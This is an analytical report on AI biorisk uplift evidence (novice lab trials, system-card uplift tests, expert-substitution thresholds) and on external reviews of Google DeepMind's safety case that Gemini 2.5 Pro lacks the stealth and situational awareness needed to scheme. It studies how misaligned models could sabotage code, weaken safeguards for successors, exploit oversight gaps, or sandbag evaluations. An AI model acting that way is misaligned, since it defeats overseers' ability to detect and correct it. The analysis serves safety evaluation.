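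If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. The counts cover only the group with models, so they do not show whether the models' advice was worse than what the other group found by searching.

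A stage that analysts classify as tacit knowledge can include decisions that depend only on information. Better advice would make a person more likely to complete such a stage, even with the same manual skill. The SecureBio and RAND researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but the improvement in advice does not by itself show how many more novices would succeed.

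In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models helped novices on seven of the eight sets of computer-based problems. Such problems include the decisions that went wrong in the laboratory trial, but not the manual work that follows.

### How long the skills take to learn

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

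| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Completing a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills, so the years it takes to develop expert judgement offer little reassurance. Their estimates come from experience rather than a controlled study, and the laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of each group mastered cell culture without a teacher, although the organisers had expected it to be harder. Only nine of the 153 people, however, completed the core sequence.

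The trial lasted eight weeks, which is near the lower end of "weeks to months", so it cannot show how many people would have succeeded with half a year. A barrier that people can overcome with practice mostly delays them, but a delay of months may be enough to make a poorly organised group give up or to give the authorities time to notice it.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Brent and McKelvey reported in 2025 that current models could guide users through a demanding virology procedure, and they questioned whether tacit knowledge was the barrier that others assumed. The laboratory trial of the same year, whose participants often received wrong advice, does not necessarily contradict them, because a model may answer precise questions correctly but not vague ones. To use a model's guidance, a novice must also notice when it is wrong.

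### Trials with experts

Most other studies have tested whether models help people write better plans. In 2024, RAND compared red teams that had AI assistance with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their attack plans. That result is now dated because the models tested are several generations old.

Anthropic has since tested whether models help people with PhD-level expertise. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which participants had to write a detailed plan for a difficult virology task, with or without a model. Graders scored each plan and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. The table's scores for the groups without models are calculated from the published ratios.

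| Model | Score with the model | Score without it | Ratio | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided to treat a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold, with a ratio of 1.97. The card gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these trials, so a reader cannot tell whether 1.97 differs meaningfully from 2, or even from 1.82.

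The time limits also differed, with two days for the Opus 4 groups and four for the Opus 4.5 groups. The extra time probably helped the people without a model, which would lower the ratio. The absolute gain from the model grew more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.33. A ratio is also an awkward measure because a model can't double people's scores if they already get more than half the marks without it.

These results provide little evidence about physical work. Participants only wrote a plan for a laboratory task. They did not carry it out, and it did not include delivery, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the trials as close to covering the full chain. Anthropic warns that success at writing such plans may correlate poorly with success in practice. It also says that a single critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable, so the average plan written with Opus 4.5 was far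 from usable.

Later results did not improve steadily. *Section 2*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6, which is worse than with Opus 4.5. The average with Mythos Preview was 4.3, below the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, although nobody produced a complete plan. The worse result with Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also suggests that a model might recognise such a trial as a test and perform below its ability.

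### AI as a substitute for scarce experts

In its newer system cards, Anthropic directly assesses whether a model can replace a human component. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. A well-resourced team with such a model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

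Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says this is hard to establish with confidence. It decided that the model does not reach CB-2 because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

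In a defensive exercise, Anthropic examined whether models can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five PhD-level biologists, each teamed with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

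For this written task, the model replaced most of the missing specialist knowledge. Five teams are too few to measure the remaining gap. Everyone involved had advanced training in biology or expert help with the model, so the result does not extend to novices. In Anthropic's other tests, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. A model may therefore help an expert move into a neighbouring field more than it helps a novice enter a first one.

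An actor's resources matter in the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. A bound based on the trial with novices would not apply to well-resourced attackers.

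The two most recent assessments reach the same conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The models seem to be saving more time while remaining weak at judging what will work. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it.

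### Laboratory automation

Machines may take over some of the laboratory work that now requires trained people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes several systems that could contribute to this shift. CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments and aims to help non-expert researchers. The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents, designed 92 small antibody-like proteins that researchers then tested successfully in a laboratory. LabOS connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so that the agents can assist during an experiment.

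Automation works best where a machine can measure the result. When OpenAI tested whether models could improve laboratory techniques, it chose a common reaction with few, well-controlled components and a clear quantity to maximise. Repeated attempts need a verifier, and such a measurement can serve as one. Work with living cells is less predictable, and an amateur's laboratory is less controlled than OpenAI's.

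*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that none of these systems demonstrates a complete attack. It concludes that the physical and tacit barriers still constrain attackers but are eroding faster than a fixed product of stages would suggest. The laboratory trial supports the claim that the barriers still hold. The evidence for faster erosion consists of examples, with no measured rate of decline, and published successes reveal little about how often automated systems fail.

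### The dispute over alternatives

The paper concedes that two of its structural assumptions are disputable: that acquisition and delivery offer enough real alternatives to count as substitutable, and that the stage estimates properly reflect how success at one stage relates to success at another. It adds that both may depend on the type of actor.

Listing several routes is not enough to settle the first question, because the routes may need the same skill. Suppose that 20 percent of actors have that skill, and that each of three routes then works independently half the time. Each route has a 10 percent chance overall, as in the earlier example. But the chance that at least one works is

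0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5 percent,

not 27.1 percent. However many such routes exist, the stage can never exceed 20 percent. The skill would then be a blocking set for the stage, and a way to supply the skill would matter more than another route. Someone who believes that a common requirement of this kind exists can accept the paper's formula and still reject its application to acquisition or delivery.

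A route also counts as an alternative only for an actor who can use it. Iraq pursued several enrichment methods at once because it had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. A small group might have the time and money for only one route. A single estimate of 10 percent could be right for that group even if a government might have several working routes through the same stage. An argument that AI adds little to the danger from amateurs can therefore be sound but give little reason to think the same of a well-funded programme.

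How success at one stage relates to success at another can matter as much as the number of routes within each stage. Suppose that 10 percent of actors are skilled and have a 50 percent chance at each of two stages, while the rest have a 5 percent chance. The average chance at each stage is 9.5 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.9 percent chance of passing both. The true figure is 2.7 percent, three times as high, because more than half of the actors who pass the first stage are skilled. The paper avoids this error in principle by estimating each chance for a given type of actor who has already passed the earlier stages, but this works only if the experts who supply the numbers make their estimates on that basis.

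AI could similarly lower several barriers at once. A model that troubleshoots laboratory work would help at every laboratory stage, and doubling the chance of success at three hard stages multiplies the overall chance by eight. But a model's poor judgement about what is feasible, which the recent system cards report, could also mislead its user at many stages. An evaluator who studies one stage at a time will miss these links between stages.

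### The measurements that are missing

For cyberattacks, evaluators can build a test network and count how often an AI model gets through it. Biology has no equivalent, and attempts at sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check an attack model's predictions against real outcomes. The probabilities for each stage are therefore expert judgements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that no published exercise yet combines stage-by-stage judgements, coverage of the full chain, comparison with an explicit baseline and acceptance by several companies. There are no agreed tests of what AI adds to formulation and delivery, and none of the indicators the paper reviews measures delivery specifically.

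The laboratory trial offers a rare check on expert judgement. Beforehand, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core sequence. The second prediction was far too high. It implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with models would succeed, but only four did. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not show whether the forecasters were wrong about how much the models would help.

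Testing it would take a larger trial with current models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 12 percent, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. A longer trial might need fewer, because more people would finish. Lab trials with trained biologists would also help, since Anthropic's experts only wrote plans and Active Site's participants were novices. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test it knows of for the CB-2 threshold dates from May 2026.

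*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sketches a future threshold that would apply when AI raises the chance of completing the chain by some ratio, for example 2, with the gains concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Alternative routes can raise or lower that ratio. If AI doubles the chance of success on each of three independent routes from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of getting through that stage rises from 27.1 to 48.8 percent, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. But AI may also open new routes to an actor. If an actor goes from one usable route to three independent ones, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance at that stage rises from 10 to 27.1 percent, a ratio of 2.7. To apply the threshold, evaluators would therefore also have to estimate how many routes each type of actor can use with and without AI, and how far those routes depend on the same skills. Much of that work would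 have to stay confidential, because a detailed public list of usable routes would help attackers.

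## Google DeepMind's safety case: are stealth and situational awareness both necessary?

Analysts estimating biological risk have to consider the different routes through each stage of an attack. A developer can try to avoid that work by naming a capability that every harmful route would need and showing that its model lacks it. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in May 2025 in a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, because scheming on that scale requires both stealth and situational awareness, and tests showed that the model fell short. In 2026, outside reviewers examined whether both capabilities are necessary.

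### The argument and its premises

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind divides it into three parts. The model must know facts about language models, including how developers usually train and deploy them and how people oversee them. It must be able to apply those facts to its aims in its current situation, and it must seek new information about that situation. Stealth is the ability to pursue an aim without overseers noticing.

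The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions) would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind's tests address only the second premise. The company based the first, that stealth and situational awareness are both necessary, on published work about AI risk and a comparison between AI systems and human employees.

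If the necessity claim is true, stealth and situational awareness are each a blocking set, and the argument contains two single-component bounds. Suppose the tests for each capability have a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model, and the errors are independent. The tests for both capabilities would then be wrong together only 1 percent of the time. For a route that needs only one of the capabilities, the chance of a wrong all-clear is 10 percent. A route that needs neither would remain open even if the tests were perfect.

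Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain that this kind of argument appealed to DeepMind because evaluators do not have to design a test for every way a misaligned model could cause harm. The disadvantage is that models will probably pass tests of such general capabilities before they become dangerous in any specific way. Shah and colleagues therefore say that developers cannot ultimately rely on these arguments alone and must add tests for particular risks. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) combines the two approaches by making general claims about a model's abilities and goals and then discussing specific pathways to catastrophe.

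### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appeared in April 2026. Its six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, without access to DeepMind's internal risk analyses or details of how its staff used the model. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

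The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, releasing its tests and listing many weaknesses itself. They counted 20 objections to the logic of the case, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, because a safety case's creators tend to look for confirmation. Shah and colleagues had recommended a similar search for counterexamples to safety arguments, but warned that such searches are better at finding weaknesses than at proving safety.

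DeepMind had described three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions, but had not argued that the list was complete. The reviewers drew up their own list of pathways to see whether severe harm could happen without stealth and situational awareness, judge how strong the evidence needed to be, and identify which systems could fail. Working independently reduced the risk that they would miss the same pathways as DeepMind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that safety engineers usually begin by identifying hazards, whereas safety cases for advanced AI tend to begin with capabilities.

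The reviewers developed four classes of pathway. The last column of the table compares each one with DeepMind's narrower claim about scheming.

| Pathway | Capabilities needed, according to the reviewers | Is it scheming? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a more capable successor later causes harm | Situational awareness probably; stealth generally not | Yes |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they lose the ability to oversee it | Neither | No |
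| A misaligned model causes harm directly, helped by the software and access around it | Less of both than DeepMind assumed | Yes |
| An employee's mistake gives a model too much access or information | Neither, though both would help | Only if the model deliberately and covertly exploits the mistake |

### True alternatives and different kinds of harm

DeepMind words its claim in two ways, and which pathways count against it depends on the wording. In a diagram in the safety case, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, it usually limits the claim to severe harm from scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

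The difference matters because DeepMind's definition of misalignment is broader than scheming. It includes cases where a model knowingly causes harm without trying to hide it. Shah and colleagues put mistakes and structural risks in separate categories, which their paper does not address. Mistakes are harms that the AI system did not know it would cause, and structural risks arise from interactions among people, organisations and AI systems where no single one is at fault. They acknowledge that real events can combine several of these categories.

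Over-reliance is mainly a structural risk. The reviewers say it could happen even with a fully aligned model, as people hand over more work and understand less of it. They consider this highly plausible without robust oversight. Over-reliance could undermine the oversight that a claim about scheming depends on, though it does not refute the claim itself. If staff no longer understand the work they are supposed to check, a misaligned model would need less stealth.

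Only some harms involving an employee's mistake fall under either claim. In one of the reviewers' examples, a coding assistant proposes a change that makes an outage more likely, a colleague approves it without noticing the problem, and the failure spreads to businesses that depend on Google's cloud services. If the model did not foresee the outage, this is an AI mistake, which DeepMind had excluded. If a misaligned model knowingly uses access that somebody gave it in error, the harm falls under the broader claim, and also under the narrower one if the model acts covertly.

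The successor pathway falls within DeepMind's scope because the company's paper discussed how sabotage of code or research could lead to severe harm later. The reviewers think AI systems may produce more code than people can check carefully, so a model could leave weaknesses behind without exceptional stealth. But they also think deliberately targeting safeguards probably requires situational awareness. This pathway is therefore evidence against the need for top human-level stealth, but a model without situational awareness still could not follow it.

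The pathway in which a misaligned model acts directly also involves substitution. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself in single sessions. In use, the surrounding software might give the model information about its situation, keep information between sessions and provide access to other systems. This support could replace some of the model's own ability to work out where it is and who is watching. The reviewers argue that it could also reduce how much stealth the model needs. They did not demonstrate either effect in an experiment, so it is unknown how much the surrounding system could replace.

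Scheming requires some stealth and some situational awareness almost by definition, since a model can hardly pursue a covert strategy against its overseers if it has no ability to avoid their notice or no idea that they exist. How much of each it needs is an open question. DeepMind set the thresholds at "top human-level" and "basic", but did not define either precisely.

The reviewers found little support for those particular levels. DeepMind had cited two sources as evidence that experts agree situational awareness is necessary. Cotra (2022) supports only the claim that deliberate scheming needs some awareness. Ngo and colleagues (2024) also describe alignment failures that need none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. A claim limited to scheming would not cover these failures.

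The reviewers suggested requiring evidence that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one. This would address pathways that need only one of them, but not pathways that need neither or those where the surrounding system supplies what the model lacks. To address these, a developer would have to narrow the claim, restrict how people use the model or test the whole deployed system.

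### The comparison with human employees

DeepMind's case for requiring top human-level stealth starts from the claim that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees its AI systems at least as well, those systems would need similar skill to do the same. This inference assumes that the human record is as good as DeepMind says, that oversight of AI will be equally strong, and that AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy.

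The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved exceptional stealth. They argue that the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks.

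These examples weaken the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but they don't refute it. Both were accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But they show that harmful changes can pass ordinary checks, and presumably some deliberate ones could too. It is also debatable whether the harm was severe. The reviewers' threshold is $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls below it. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold open, so even the CrowdStrike failure might not qualify.

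DeepMind listed several ways AI might differ from human employees. An AI system might act too fast for overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that reviewers cannot understand. Companies might also oversee it less closely to save money. Each of these could reduce how much stealth the system needs, so whether stealth is necessary depends on how a company uses and oversees the model.

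Extra opportunities matter most when overseers catch a harmful action but let the model continue. If they treat nine out of ten caught actions as ordinary errors, the model is like a network intruder whom defenders notice one time in ten, and a 1 percent chance of success per attempt again becomes about 9 percent overall. The overseers' response to caught actions can therefore matter as much as their detection rate.

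The argument depends on oversight, so it is partly a control argument. A pure inability argument would hold even on an unmonitored server, but the stealth threshold has no clear meaning when nobody is monitoring the model. DeepMind's claim covers deployment inside the company, so assuming some oversight is reasonable. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not specify who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or even whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

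### The August follow-up

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in a different setting. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' software. The company's safety case against scheming combines DeepMind's inability argument, physical limits on the robots, and checks on the agent's code.

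Barrett and colleagues list 18 objections to this case. They file 11 under inability, four under control and three under the structure of the argument. These are some of the objections that bear on DeepMind's reasoning:

| Objection | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| AI might act faster than overseers can respond, regardless of stealth | Unresolved | High |
| Tools, memory and context might add stealth that the tested model lacks | Open | High |
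| The tests of the two capabilities rely on the same method | Open | High |
| Harm might arise without stealth | Unresolved | Moderate |
| "Basic situational awareness" is too vague to test | Open | Moderate |

Barrett and colleagues classify the objection about speed as one about control, but it challenges the claim that an AI system under human oversight needs top human-level stealth. A system that can do serious damage before anyone reacts does not need to stay hidden for long. RobotCorp's answer is to keep the agent's code out of its products until the code has passed review, however fast the agent works. This is sensible for software changes but would not help where an agent can act directly on a live system. The review is also a control, so it does not defend the inability argument against the objection.

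Because both sets of tests use the same method, the two separate bounds offer less protection than they seemed to. If a flaw in the method makes both sets miss capabilities together, the chance of wrongly judging the model safe in the earlier example could be as high as 10 percent, even for routes that need both capabilities.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that there is "a strong case for removing the inability related branch", and they expect a future version to do so. They tested whether the claim that all scheming routes need both capabilities, though not strictly true, might be a simplification close enough for the decision, and decided that it was not. They were also surprised that DeepMind had made the claim without first showing that every pathway fits it.

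The follow-up is only limited evidence against DeepMind's original claim. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the follow-up is not independent. The severity ratings are judgements, and Barrett and colleagues caution that an open objection does not mean the case will fail. RobotCorp also sets a far stricter standard than DeepMind, since it counts any death or any loss above $10 million as unacceptable. Most importantly, a customer who buys Gemini does not get DeepMind's internal oversight, so an argument that depends on that oversight might work for DeepMind but be of little use to RobotCorp.

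### A claim with an expiry date

DeepMind's paper limited the argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro and "immediate successors" within four months. Counting from the paper's publication, that period ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared. Shah and colleagues had also said that inability arguments suited the models of the time but "may stop applying soon". The review therefore does not show that DeepMind was still relying on the claim in 2026. The reviewers were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

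The reviewers object that the four-month limit was not tied to anything measurable. Developers are working to improve the abilities behind both stealth and situational awareness, because a model that can plan and understand its surroundings is more useful. A sudden improvement could invalidate the argument before the four months are up. In the successor pathway, weaknesses that a model leaves behind could also matter months or years later, after the argument about that model has expired.

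The 2025 argument should not be extended to newer models without new evidence. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. This finding concerns the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, but it is a further reason to require new evidence. Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

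Google DeepMind still tracks stealth and situational awareness. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and did not tie them to explicit limits on acceptable risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model reaches this level when its capabilities mean that significant undermining of human control "cannot be ruled out". The commentary calls this definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level. Tracking the two capabilities requires a weaker assumption than the 2025 argument did, because they can give useful warning of some dangers even if other routes to severe harm do not need them.
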